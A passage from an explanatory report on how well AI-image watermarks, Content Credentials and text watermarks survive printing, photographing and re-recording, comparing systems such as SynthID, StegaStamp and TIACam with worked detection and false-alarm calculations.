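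How a watermarking system restores alignment seems to matter more for surviving geometric changes than when it adds the mark. Cao and colleagues argue in their survey that marks added after an image is generated are vulnerable to these changes because they aren't part of how the picture is made, but SynTag's comparison doesn't support that as a general rule. Two such marks, MBRS and RivaGAN, were still detectable in 74% and 79% of the geometrically altered images, far more than either noise-based mark without a tag. StegaStamp's was detectable in only 24%, probably because its decoder relies on a separate step to straighten the picture first.

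Google adds SynthID to finished images for mostly practical reasons. Gowal and colleagues explain that the same mark works for all of Google's current and future models, while a mark built into a model changes with each version and may need its own detector. Running a generator backwards to detect a mark also takes a lot of computation, and they expect detection to happen far more often than marking.

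### Invisibility, payload and robustness

A simplified model shows why a watermark can't have as much as anyone would like of all three. Suppose a pattern of strength a covers N pixels, the pixels are shared equally among C bits, and each pixel has random noise of strength σ. The decoder averages the pixels for each bit, so

bit accuracy = Φ(a√(N/C) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Suppose a 100-bit payload reaches 99%. Doubling it to 200 bits gives each bit half as many pixels, and accuracy drops to 95%. Getting back to 99% takes a pattern 41% stronger. If the designer instead keeps 100 bits and halves the strength to hide the mark better, accuracy drops to 88%.

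Check bits take up pixels that could otherwise strengthen the message bits. In this model, a picture that holds 96 bits at 99% accuracy could hold StegaStamp's 56 message bits alone at 99.9%. The chance of reading the whole message would be 94% without check bits and 99.7% with them, so they are worthwhile. If the 96 bits are read at only 90% accuracy, the chance is about 7% without check bits and 3% with them. For very damaged photos, a short message with a strong pattern therefore works better than one with check bits added.

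Neural networks don't divide up pixels this neatly, but StegaStamp shows the same trade. Its developers trained versions with different message lengths, tuned each to reach at least 95% bit accuracy, and measured how much the picture changed. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a higher figure means a smaller change:

| Message length | PSNR | Typical change per pixel, out of 255 |
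| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 bits | 29.9 dB | 8 |
| 100 bits | 28.5 dB | 10 |
| 150 bits | 26.5 dB | 12 |
| 200 bits | 21.8 dB | 21 |

They settled on 100 bits. With only 50, the check bits would have left room for fewer than a billion different messages.

Newer watermarks are harder to see. In the same test, Chen and colleagues measured 35.9 dB for their own 100-bit mark and 27.2 dB for StegaStamp, which means a typical change of about 4 levels instead of 11. One way to make a mark less noticeable is to concentrate it in textured parts of the picture, such as a crowd, rather than smooth ones, such as the sky. Qin and colleagues train their network with a loss that favors this placement. The pattern can still be coarse, which matters because a camera would lose a fine one.

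Enlarging the pattern also helps. TrustMark, a watermark from Adobe and the University of Surrey, shrinks each picture to 256 pixels, calculates the pattern at that size, and stretches it to fit the original. A stripe pattern that repeats every 2 pixels at the small size repeats every 8 on the 1,024-pixel rally picture, so a phone can resolve it from much further away. *TrustMark* (Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse, 2023) introduced this method so that the mark would work on pictures of any size, but it should also help with printing.

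TrustMark adjusts the balance between picture quality and robustness through α, the weight on picture quality in its loss. On one set of images, raising α from 20 to 27.5 improved the PSNR from 41.5 to 43.3 dB and lowered bit accuracy after digital distortions from 97% to 95%. The effect isn't fully predictable, though. When Gowal and colleagues tested both settings, the one that favours quality was more robust overall.

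### What an AI image company would choose

A company that runs a general-purpose image generator has good reasons to use a fainter watermark than a poster needs. Gowal and colleagues write that companies developing these models mainly aim for quality, and that watermarking can be an afterthought. While developing SynthID, they showed colleagues marked and unmarked versions of images side by side. They aimed for a mark that even people who knew what to look for could identify only about half the time, as they would by guessing.

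StegaStamp would fail that standard. Google's team compared eight watermarks in a study with outside raters, and StegaStamp produced the most visible flaws. Its developers also report that the pattern sometimes shows in large smooth areas.

The choice of training distortions also depends on the product. Google's team looked for changes that people can easily make on a phone or computer, such as cropping, compression, filters and added text. Most AI images probably never get printed, so a stronger mark would have drawbacks for every user but help with only a few images. Posters can also be hard to watermark because, according to Gowal and colleagues, logos and images with a few uniform colours are among the hardest to mark invisibly. A company may decide not to mark nearly uniform images at all.

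An invisible watermark could still survive printing, since training for blur and perspective helps with both digital and physical damage. A company can also improve the decoder after the pictures are in circulation. It can't change the marks already in those pictures, but if enough of the pattern is on a printed poster, a decoder trained later on photographs of prints might read marks that the current decoder can't.

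## How well do watermarks survive in tests?

Designers usually test their own watermarks under conditions they chose themselves, so published results are hard to compare. In February 2026, Tanvir and colleagues put their own system, TIACam, and several others through the same physical tests. They used more than 300 photographs of images on monitors, taken with various phones, and more than 200 of prints, taken in different lighting and from different viewpoints. They also tested screenshots, including meme-style crops on varied backgrounds.

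### Bit accuracy on screens and paper

The rivals included HiDDeN, PIMoG and StegaStamp, along with three newer watermarks that aim mainly to survive digital editing: DWSF, MuST and WOFA. WOFA, for example, is meant to be readable from a fragment of a stolen picture. With 100-bit messages, the average bit accuracy was:

| System | Photographed screen | Photographed print | Screenshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
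| HiDDeN | 68.8% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| DWSF | 71.8% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| WOFA | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.8% |
| MuST | 80.6% | 72.3% | 64.1% |
| PIMoG | 80.1% | 72.3% | 78.6% |
| StegaStamp | 91.2% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| TIACam | 98.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

Every system did worse on prints than on screens except StegaStamp, which did equally well on both. PIMoG scored almost 8 points lower on paper, which fits its design, since it simulates only the distortions of a photographed screen.

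WOFA's results suggest that digital tests can overstate how well a watermark survives printing and photographing. WOFA read more than 90% of the bits when the researchers rotated its marked images by up to 45 degrees in software, but 70% from photographed prints.

StegaStamp's 91.3% is well below the 98.7% average in its developers' darkroom tests. Less controlled conditions probably explain part of the drop, and image size may explain some of the rest. Tanvir and colleagues resized all images to 128 by 128 pixels, while StegaStamp normally works at 400 by 400. If they used the smaller size for StegaStamp too, each pixel replaced a block of about three by three, and any pattern that repeated more often than about every six original pixels would have disappeared.

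Tanvir and colleagues also ran the rival systems themselves, and they had more reason to get good results from TIACam than from the others. TIACam's 4-point lead over StegaStamp on prints could therefore shrink or disappear in someone else's test. StegaStamp's 19-point lead over PIMoG is more convincing because it is large and the researchers had no stake in either system.

The distortions used in training also made a large difference to TIACam. It normally trains against a network that searches for the most harmful camera-like distortions. With a fixed set of distortions instead, its accuracy on prints fell from 95% to 87%, below StegaStamp's.

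Shortening StegaStamp's message from 100 bits to 30 raised its accuracy on prints only from 91.3% to 92.2%. The shorter message gave each bit more than three times as many pixels, so if random pixel noise had caused the errors, a rough model predicts that accuracy should have risen to about 99%. The small gain suggests that much of the loss had another cause. Misalignment is a likely one, since it can spoil every bit in a photo at once.

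### From bit accuracy to detection

Somebody who uploads a photo of the rally poster needs to know whether it carries a mark, and an average bit accuracy doesn't answer that directly. Suppose the checker knows which 100 bits to look for. If an unmarked image matches each bit with a 50% chance, the chance of at least k matches is

P(k or more) = Σ C(100, i) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed from i = k to 100

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. A threshold of 66 matches, which gives roughly one false alarm per thousand unmarked images, is too low for a tool that checks millions of photos. With a threshold of 74 matches, the false positive rate falls to about 0.8 in a million. Ten million unmarked photos would then set off about eight false alarms, compared with about 9,000 at the lower threshold.

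If errors strike each bit independently, the print results for three of the systems translate into these chances:

| System | Bit accuracy on prints | At least 66 matches | At least 74 matches | All 100 bits right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiDDeN | 65.7% | 52% | 5% | Practically never |
| PIMoG | 72.3% | 93% | 40% | Practically never |
| StegaStamp | 91.3% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 in 9,000 |

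PIMoG's detection rate more than halves between the two thresholds, though the photos are the same.

StegaStamp's mark is easy to detect in this calculation, but its message is usually unreadable. In an average photo, about eight of its 96 bits would be wrong, more than its error-correcting code can repair.

The threshold also has to rise if the checker doesn't know which message to expect. Suppose a company gives each of a million customers a different 100-bit identifier and compares every photo with all of them. Each comparison is another chance for a false match, so keeping the overall false-match rate at one in a million requires a rate of one in a trillion per comparison, which means 85 of the 100 bits must match. StegaStamp would still pass about 99% of the time, but PIMoG would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

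Real errors are unlikely to be independent, which could change these estimates a great deal. Suppose StegaStamp read every bit correctly in 80% of the photos and only 56.5% of the bits in the other 20%, perhaps because the decoder was misaligned. The average bit accuracy would still be 91.3%, but the detection rate at 74 matches would fall from almost 100% to 80%, and the chance of reading the whole message would rise from 1 in 9,000 to 80%.

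The small benefit of shorter messages suggests something like this happens, though probably in a less extreme form. Tanvir and colleagues report averages rather than the share of photos that would pass a given threshold, so their results can't show how large the effect is.

### Why a near match can be the wrong picture

TIACam needs a different threshold because it doesn't put a mark in the picture. Its network describes a picture's content with a list of 1,024 numbers, called features. To register a picture, the software leaves the pixels alone and calculates a set of reference codes that turn the features into the chosen message. The estimate for bit i is

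Ŵᵢ = σ(F · Cᵢ)

where F is the list of features after a small adjustment fitted to the same picture, Cᵢ is the code for that bit, and F · Cᵢ multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The function σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, and anything from 0.5 up counts as a 1.

Suppose a picture has only two features, 2 and −1, and carries the two-bit message 10. The codes could be (1, 0) for the first bit and (0, 1) for the second. The totals are then 2 and −1, which σ turns into about 0.88 and 0.27, so the decoder reads 10. If a photo of the printed picture shifts the features to 1.6 and −0.4, both totals keep their signs and the decoder still reads 10.

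As with a fingerprint, a company would have to register every image it generates and keep a set of codes for each. If nobody had registered the picture of the rally before it was printed, there would be nothing to recover from the poster.

TIACam's features hold up well when a picture is photographed because the network learns to match pictures, and distorted copies of them, with their captions. A picture of a rally therefore keeps similar features when it is blurred and tilted, but a different picture of a rally may have similar features too.

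The researchers tested this with 200 pairs of AI images, each pair generated from the same caption. In each pair, they registered one image with a 100-bit message and tried to read the message from the other. On average, 84% of the bits matched. The average was the same when they included attempts to read the message from the caption's features alone.

An 84% match is well above the threshold of 74. If the bits were independent, more than 99% of these wrong pictures would pass. The calculation for random guessing gave fewer than one false match in a million, but it assumes that an unregistered picture matches each bit by chance. In TIACam, all 100 codes rely on the same features, so a picture with similar content can match most of them at once.

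Raising the threshold to 90 matches would help. If errors were independent, about 99% of photographed prints would still pass, but so would about 6% of different pictures with the same caption. Both figures could be worse in practice because the bits are linked. False matches could be a serious problem for a public checker. The caption "A huge rally in a city square" describes many AI images and many real photographs, so the checker could match a photo of a real rally to the record of a fake one.

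Tanvir and colleagues report that TIACam also fails when something covers more than about two-thirds of the image, because too much of the content is missing. Their system reads the whole photo without first locating the picture in it, and they expect that adding this step would improve the results. That step would probably matter for the stranger's photo if the poster filled only a fifth of the frame.

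### What Google measured for SynthID

AI companies don't use StegaStamp or TIACam on their public image generators, so those results are only indirect evidence about the marks on most AI pictures. SynthID is the most important mark to test because several large companies now use it.

Gowal and colleagues describe its training as a search for an encoder f and a decoder g that make as few mistakes as possible on average:

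minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked)]

subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a randomly chosen distortion and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark in a distorted picture, and the second for reporting a mark in a distorted picture that has none. The last line limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. StegaStamp trains its decoder to read messages, not to recognise unmarked pictures, so its loss has no equivalent of the second term.

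SynthID produces a separate detection score as well as an estimate of each payload bit. To decide whether a score is high enough, Google's team compares it with the scores of n unmarked pictures:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the tested picture, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, and the tested picture passes at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With n unmarked pictures, p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a strict threshold requires a lot of them. A false positive rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

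Those pictures also need to resemble the ones people will check. Halftone or moiré patterns might raise the scores of unmarked photographs, so a detector for prints should also be calibrated with photographs of unmarked prints.

The published results are for SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners. The team took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, marked them, and applied 30 kinds of distortion. They tested each distortion at random strengths and at its most severe setting. The single detection threshold gave an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the severe distortions. They compared SynthID with several other systems, including StegaStamp and WAM, a watermark from Meta:

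| Distortions at their most severe | SynthID detected | WAM detected | StegaStamp detected | SynthID bit accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 100% | 84% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Overlays, such as text or logos | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Spatial, such as rotation | 99.97% | 76% | 15–16% | 99.8% |
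| Combinations | 98.06% | 56% | 27–28% | 89.5% |
| All of them | 99.72% | 83% | 67% | 98.1% |

SynthID missed 1.94% of the pictures with severe combined distortions, about seven times its overall miss rate of 0.28%, but every other system in the comparison missed more than 40% of them. When the combined distortions had random strengths, which are closer to everyday editing, SynthID missed 0.04% of the pictures.

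Reading the payload was much harder. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 136 bits right is about one in four million at 89.5% bit accuracy, and only about 7% at the overall accuracy of 98.1%. These estimates leave out error correction, which could raise the chances considerably.

Google's team also found that the detection rate for severe combinations fell from 98% to about 92% when they counted matching payload bits instead of using the separate detection score.

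The 99.72% measures digital robustness, because all of the distortions that Gowal and colleagues describe are changes that software makes to a file. They don't mention printing a picture, photographing it on a screen, or recapturing it in any other way.

Watermarking systems can rank very differently in digital and physical tests. StegaStamp did very badly on spatial distortions in Google's test, but it was the best of the pixel-changing systems that Tanvir and colleagues tested by photographing printed images.

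### How widely companies use SynthID

The number of marked pictures has grown quickly. In 2025, Gowal and colleagues reported a total of more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later, gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) put the figure above 180 billion pieces of content. The two totals may not count the same things, since the first includes individual video frames and the second also covers partner companies' output.

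On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone, after limiting it to selected testers for more than a year. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes the detector as a standalone platform for content from Google's AI tools and those of its partners. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists the supported sources as Google, OpenAI, which joined in May 2026, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. The detector accepts images, video and audio.

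Someone checking the rally poster could therefore test for watermarks from several of the most widely used image generators with one upload. Anyone can now photograph a printed AI picture and see whether the detector finds its watermark.

At least one prominent case shows the mark surviving outside a laboratory. In summer 2026, a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell circulated after he went to hospital. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still detectable after people took screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms. That fits Google's test results, but the image was only shared digitally. News stories are also a biased sample, because marks that disappear unnoticed don't get reported.

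False alarms have also been reported. In October 2026, two weeks after the public launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) said that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Five cases are too few to estimate a false positive rate. But even the 0.1% rate in Google's tests would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million unmarked pictures, so a popular public tool needs a much lower rate. Raising the detection threshold would lower the rate, but the detector would also miss more of the faint marks likely to remain in photographs of prints.

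### Independent tests on printed pictures

There appears to be no published independent test of how often SynthID, or any other invisible mark that AI companies put on their images, survives printing and photographing. Public descriptions of SynthID focus on digital changes. For example, *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a mark that a detector should still be able to read after cropping, compression, filters or a screenshot.

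Some outside researchers are less confident than Google that SynthID survives even digital changes. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of detecting fake faces, cites work by Han and colleagues in which basic image alterations weakened SynthID's signal. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's figures, because a signal can lose much of its strength and still stay above the detection threshold. The study also cites an attack by Liu and colleagues that uses a generative model to rebuild a picture without its watermark. This is deliberate removal, which printing doesn't involve.

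There are reasons to expect SynthID to survive some photographs of prints. Training on perspective changes and blur improved StegaStamp's results on printed images the most, and SynthID withstands severe spatial distortions almost perfectly in software tests. Its separate detection score should also help detect the watermark when the payload is too damaged to read.

The main reason for doubt is WOFA, which handled rotation, scaling and shifting well in software but did poorly when printed, so resistance to geometric changes isn't enough. SynthID's mark is also much harder to see than StegaStamp's, and a fainter pattern generally leaves less for a camera to record. The detector probably has a fair chance with a close, sharp photo of a good print, and a much lower one with a distant or tilted photo. Neither chance can be given as a percentage without measurements.

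Researchers could run a small test with the public detector. They could generate pictures with several of the supported tools, upload the original files to confirm that the detector finds the marks, and then print the pictures and photograph them from different distances and angles. They would also need to print and photograph unmarked pictures in the same way to check for false alarms.

A few hundred photos would be enough to give a good estimate of how often a watermark survives. If the detector found the mark in about half of 200 photos, the true detection rate would probably be within 7 percentage points of that. If it found the mark in all of 300 photos, the true miss rate would probably be below 1%.

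False alarms would be harder to measure because they should be rare. Researchers would need about 3,000 photographs of unmarked prints without a single false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the detector's terms bar bulk queries. Outsiders can therefore test by hand whether marks survive on paper, but they would probably need Google's cooperation to measure the false alarm rate for printed pictures.

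## What happens to Content Credentials when a picture leaves its file?

A watermark that survives on a printed rally poster might show that AI made the picture, but it can hold little more than an identifier. The C2PA manifest holds the fuller record, including which tool made the picture and any edits. The manifest stays in the original file, so a checker who has only a photo of the poster must find a copy of the manifest elsewhere.

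### How a generator makes the record

When the generator finishes the picture, its software writes a list of statements called assertions. C2PA requires two in every manifest. One lists actions, and here it would record that a trained AI model created the picture. The other, the hard binding, contains a hash of the file.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. C2PA recommends SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives an unrelated code. The software leaves the manifest's own part of the file out of the hash, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the file's hash, which would no longer match the one stored in the manifest.

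The software then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key. It attaches a certificate containing the matching public key so anyone can check the signature. It can also request a signed time-stamp from an outside authority, which proves the manifest existed by a certain date. If somebody edits an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they edit the claim to fix that, the signature is no longer valid.

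If the user then crops the picture in editing software that supports C2PA, the software adds a new manifest, which refers to the old one as its parent. C2PA calls the newest manifest the active manifest.

### What a validator checks

In version 2.3 of its standard, C2PA (2026) lists the stages of validation "in no particular order", but some of them depend on others. A validator could check the original rally file like this:

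1. Find the active manifest. If the file contains none, look for a copy elsewhere, such as at a web address given in the file's other metadata.
2. Use the public key to check the signature on the claim.
3. Check the time-stamp, then whether the certificate was valid at that time, whether its issuer has revoked it, and whether it traces back to an authority on the validator's trust list.
4. Recalculate the hash of each assertion and compare it with the claim.
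5. Check the records of any earlier versions or components.
6. Recalculate the hash of the file and compare it with the hard binding.

A manifest that follows the format rules is "Well-Formed". It is also "Valid" if its signature and certificate pass their checks, and "Trusted" if the validator also trusts the signer. The picture gets a separate result and is valid only if the file's hash matches too. A trusted manifest can therefore accompany a picture that fails validation.

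Even if a file passes every check, it remains unclear how much to rely on the result. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* warns against using C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures for now, even though the files would often be intact.

### Why the record can't pass through paper or a lens

A printed poster has no metadata, and a phone that photographs it creates a new file. Unless the phone signs its photos, a validator finds no manifest in that file. Links to copies of the manifest stored elsewhere are also lost, because they were in the original file's metadata or depended on its web address.

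Somebody with the original file could copy its manifest into a stranger's photo of the picture. The signature would pass because the manifest hasn't changed, but the photo file's hash wouldn't match the one in the manifest. C2PA requires the validator to reject the manifest because the validator can't distinguish an altered picture from a manifest attached to the wrong file.

A better camera wouldn't help, because the hash depends on the file's bytes, not on how the picture looks. Even a scan that recovered every pixel value would fail if the scanner compressed the file differently or wrote a new date into it. Reading 90% of a watermark's bits correctly is strong evidence that the mark is present, but a 60% match between two hashes doesn't indicate whether the files are related.

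This strictness is deliberate. If a hash tolerated the changes that a camera makes, it would also tolerate a good deal of retouching.

### What pictures already lose online

Many pictures lose their credentials without being printed. Taking a screenshot removes them, and C2PA acknowledges that platforms without C2PA support routinely remove or corrupt manifests, especially social media sites that resize or recompress pictures. Resizing a picture changes its hash, so a platform that does this has to keep the metadata and also sign a new manifest that records the change.

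Some companies now preserve the manifest when they process an image. Fastly, which resizes and compresses images for other companies' websites, announced in *C2PA support enhancements available for all Image Optimizer customers* that its service can keep the manifest and sign a record of its own changes. The feature works with every image format the service supports except JPEG XL. It can only preserve a manifest that is still in the file when it reaches Fastly, so a single earlier step without C2PA support can remove it.

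In its warning about social media, C2PA doesn't name platforms or say how often they strip credentials. It does name *The New York Times* among publishers that remove image metadata, but the survey it links to dates from 2019. A platform can also change its practice with a software update. Anyone can test a platform by uploading a signed picture, downloading it and running both copies through a validator, although the platform's app and website may treat pictures differently.

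Most pictures probably don't have Content Credentials in the first place. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, write that only a few devices and applications use the technology so far. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), published with the US agency's Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, advises against automatically treating a picture as less trustworthy because it lacks provenance information.

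### How a durable credential works

C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the manifest online and make it possible to find that copy from the picture itself. It calls the result a durable Content Credential. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*, from an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, describes how to make one. For the rally picture, the generator's software would:

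1. Hide a watermark in the picture, containing a short identifier and an indication of where to find the manifest.
2. Calculate a fingerprint of the picture.
3. Write the identifier and the fingerprint into the manifest as soft bindings.
4. Sign the manifest.
5. Put one copy in the file and another in an online store.

The watermark has to come before the hard binding, because it changes the pixels and therefore the hash.

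To recover Content Credentials from a photo of the picture, a tool reads the identifier in the watermark and looks up the matching manifest in a manifest store. It then compares the fingerprint in the manifest with a new one computed from the photo, in case someone has copied the watermark from another picture. Finally, it checks the manifest's signature.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a working system that uses the TrustMark watermark to find an image's manifest. In its example, a program decodes a 68-bit identifier from an image, then sends both the identifier and the image to Adobe's store. The store returns the name of a matching manifest, and the program downloads that manifest.

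The recovered manifest still doesn't match the stranger's photo byte for byte. Under the standard, a soft binding must not be used in place of a hard one, and tools should not display data for a picture that isn't valid. Tools that display it anyway must warn users not to attribute it to the signer. However, tools are expected to show users recovered credentials for review under C2PA's implementation guidance. A tool could reasonably satisfy both by presenting the record as the history of a similar-looking original and telling users that nobody has signed the photo itself.

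A newsroom could also sign a new manifest for the stranger's photo and list the recovered one as an ingredient. C2PA describes a broadcaster doing something similar after its older software strips a manifest. The new manifest is bound to the new file and records that the provenance was lost and later retrieved.

### Finding the right store

Companies and industries run their own stores, and C2PA lets each operator set its own policies. Because there is no central store, a tool has to look for the right watermark and query the right store.

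In the simplest arrangement, a company builds its watermark or fingerprint method and the address of its store into its own tool, but the tool then can't find anyone else's records. C2PA publishes a list of watermark and fingerprint methods, and an entry can include the address of a store. A "signposting" watermark could identify the other marks in a picture, but on a poster it would have to survive printing too.

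C2PA has defined a common set of requests so that one tool can search many stores, but the stores' operators can still restrict access. Adobe's example request includes an API key, a code that identifies an authorised program, and most people who see a picture at a bus stop wouldn't have one.

Records may also be missing for good reasons. C2PA recommends making storage optional and letting creators remove records or hide them from public searches. The Content Authenticity Initiative gives the example of a photojournalist who keeps everything off outside servers for privacy.

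### Searching by appearance

If the tool can't read a watermark, it can search by fingerprint. One simple method of making a fingerprint shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest, giving 64 bits. Blur, noise and compression barely affect such large squares. Darkening the whole picture lowers the average along with the squares, so most bits stay the same.

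A shadow across half the poster would change some bits, but the background is a bigger problem. If the poster fills a fifth of the frame, it covers only about 13 of the 64 squares, so someone has to crop and straighten the photo before searching.

Even then, the fingerprint won't match exactly, so the search has to accept near matches. Suppose a store holds a billion fingerprints, and unrelated pictures agree on each bit half the time. If the search allows up to 5 bits to differ, about one search in 2,200 returns an unrelated picture. If it allows 10, to make up for shadows and careless cropping, it returns about ten unrelated pictures on average. A search of a real store would probably return more with this fingerprint, because many photographs share features such as a bright sky at the top.

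Adobe uses a more elaborate fingerprint produced by a neural network, which should distinguish better between different pictures. But any fingerprint that still matches after more damage will also match more pictures that merely look alike, and attackers can try to make a picture that matches someone else's record.

This is why C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches. The reviewer can compare the photo with any thumbnail stored in the manifest, but C2PA doesn't require one, and a store has to keep only the manifest, not the picture. A reviewer might therefore have a signed record that AI made a picture, but no way to see whether that picture is the one on the poster.

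Like TIACam, a fingerprint search can't find a picture that nobody registered, such as one made with an open model on a home computer.

### The poster's route back to its record

For the stranger's photo to lead back to the original manifest through the watermark, all of the following have to go right:

| Stage | What has to be true | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the picture | The company added an identifier and stored the manifest | The watermark only says that AI made the picture, or nobody stored a copy |
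| Printing and photographing | The photo preserves enough of the watermark to recover the whole identifier | The stranger stood too far away, or glare covered part of the poster |
| Choosing a tool | The tool looks for this watermark and knows which store to ask | The tool only supports another company's system |
| Reaching the store | The store still exists and answers the checker | The operator has closed it or requires a key |
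| Finding the record | The manifest is still there and open to searches | The creator has removed or hidden it |
| Confirming the match | The fingerprints agree, or a person recognises the picture | The wall and the bus stop change the fingerprint, or there is no thumbnail |
| Validating the manifest | The signature and certificate pass | The certificate has expired and the manifest has no time-stamp |

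If each stage independently worked 90% of the time, the whole process would succeed 48% of the time. A fingerprint search can make up for an unreadable watermark, but not for a missing record or a closed store.

Many of these failures look the same to the checker, who sees only that the tool found no credentials. Somebody also has to start the search, since C2PA advises tools to inform users before querying a store, for example by asking them to opt in. If the stranger's phone signs its photos, the tool may find the phone's new manifest and never look for the older one.

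### Evidence from printed pictures

NSA and its partners say recent experiments have shown that durable credentials are useful for recovering Content Credentials from printed copies. They don't give a success rate there or describe the printers, distances or lighting, so the statement is evidence that recovery can work, but not of how often it does. The Content Authenticity Initiative likewise says that watermarks can survive "pictures of pictures", but gives no measurements. C2PA's example of tracing an AI image, a fake picture of a famous monument destroyed by a flood, is hypothetical and involves a screenshot.

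Adobe's documentation doesn't include a print test, but the settings in its example allow a rough estimate. The error-correcting code covers 96 bits, including the 68-bit identifier, and can repair up to four errors, like StegaStamp's. TrustMark reached bit accuracies of 95% to 97% after digital distortions. At those accuracies, the tool would recover the identifier 47% to 84% of the time if errors were independent. The recovery rate would probably be lower for photographed prints.

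A company that expected people to print its pictures could use a shorter identifier and spend the spare bits on repair. The table compares Adobe's setting with a 40-bit identifier in the same 96 bits, assuming a store with a billion randomly chosen identifiers:

| Identifier | Errors the code can repair | Recovered at 95% bit accuracy | Recovered at 90% bit accuracy | Chance that a misread identifier belongs to another picture |
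| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68 bits | 4 | 47% | 3% | 1 in 300 billion |
| 40 bits | 8 | 95% | 37% | 1 in 1,100 |

The shorter identifier would make recovery from a poster much more likely, but misread identifiers would sometimes lead to the wrong record. The store would then depend more on the fingerprint check.

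## Do AI text, video and sound keep their marks when printed, filmed or re-recorded?

Whoever put up the rally poster could also hand out a leaflet written by a chatbot, show an AI video on a screen and play an AI voice through a loudspeaker. The leaflet's watermark has the best chance of surviving because it lies in the choice of words, which printing doesn't change.

### How word choice carries a mark

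A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the words fit them.

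Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, describe a common way to do this. The key gives each candidate token v a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 60% and the number 0.5, while "overcast" has 40% and 0.8. The values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". Averaged over all possible keys, each word still wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.

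The detector gives each token the score −ln(1 − R), which is 1.6 for "overcast" here. Scores average 1 in text written without the key and more in marked text, because the marking tends to select tokens with high values of R. Suppose the leaflet has 200 tokens, about 150 words, and its scores average 1.3, for a total of 260. Unmarked text of that length would total about 200, give or take 14, and only about one such text in 21,000 would reach 260.

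### From paper back to words

Printing and scanning blur the leaflet's letters just as they blur a picture. The picture stays blurred, but character recognition software matches each blurred shape in the text to a letter from a small alphabet. If it matches a blurred "e" to "e", it recovers the letter exactly.

Each recognition error does more harm than it seems to, because the detector also needs the preceding words to recalculate a number. If the key uses the last three tokens, one misread token spoils its own score and the next three. When a share e of the tokens is misread at random, the share of scores that keep their signal is (1 − e)⁴. If every word is one token, the leaflet would do this well:

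| Misread words | Scores that keep their signal | Average total | How often unmarked text scores as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 260 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1% | 96% | 258 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 5% | 81% | 249 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 25% | 32% | 219 | 1 in 11 |

Software that misreads 1% of letters gets about 5% of five-letter words wrong. The leaflet's average total would then be barely above the 247 needed for a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the detector might well miss it. The detector would be much less likely to miss a leaflet twice as long, because at the same error rate, unmarked text of that length would reach the marked leaflet's average total only about once in 380,000 tries.

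The estimate is slightly optimistic. Recognition errors can split a word into several tokens, according to *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024), and each extra token adds a meaningless score. Line-end hyphens and page numbers also interfere with detection. Unlike the pixels of a poster, however, recognised text can be checked against the page and corrected by eye, which would restore nearly the whole mark.

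There seems to be no published test of an AI company's text watermark on actual paper. *Evaluating Durability* (2024) tested watermarked text with recognition errors and other damage, but the recognition errors were simulated.

A printed document, like a printed picture, does not carry the signed metadata from its file. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, says that only richer file formats can hold such metadata, and recommends combining it with a watermark for general-purpose text.

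### Short texts and rewritten ones

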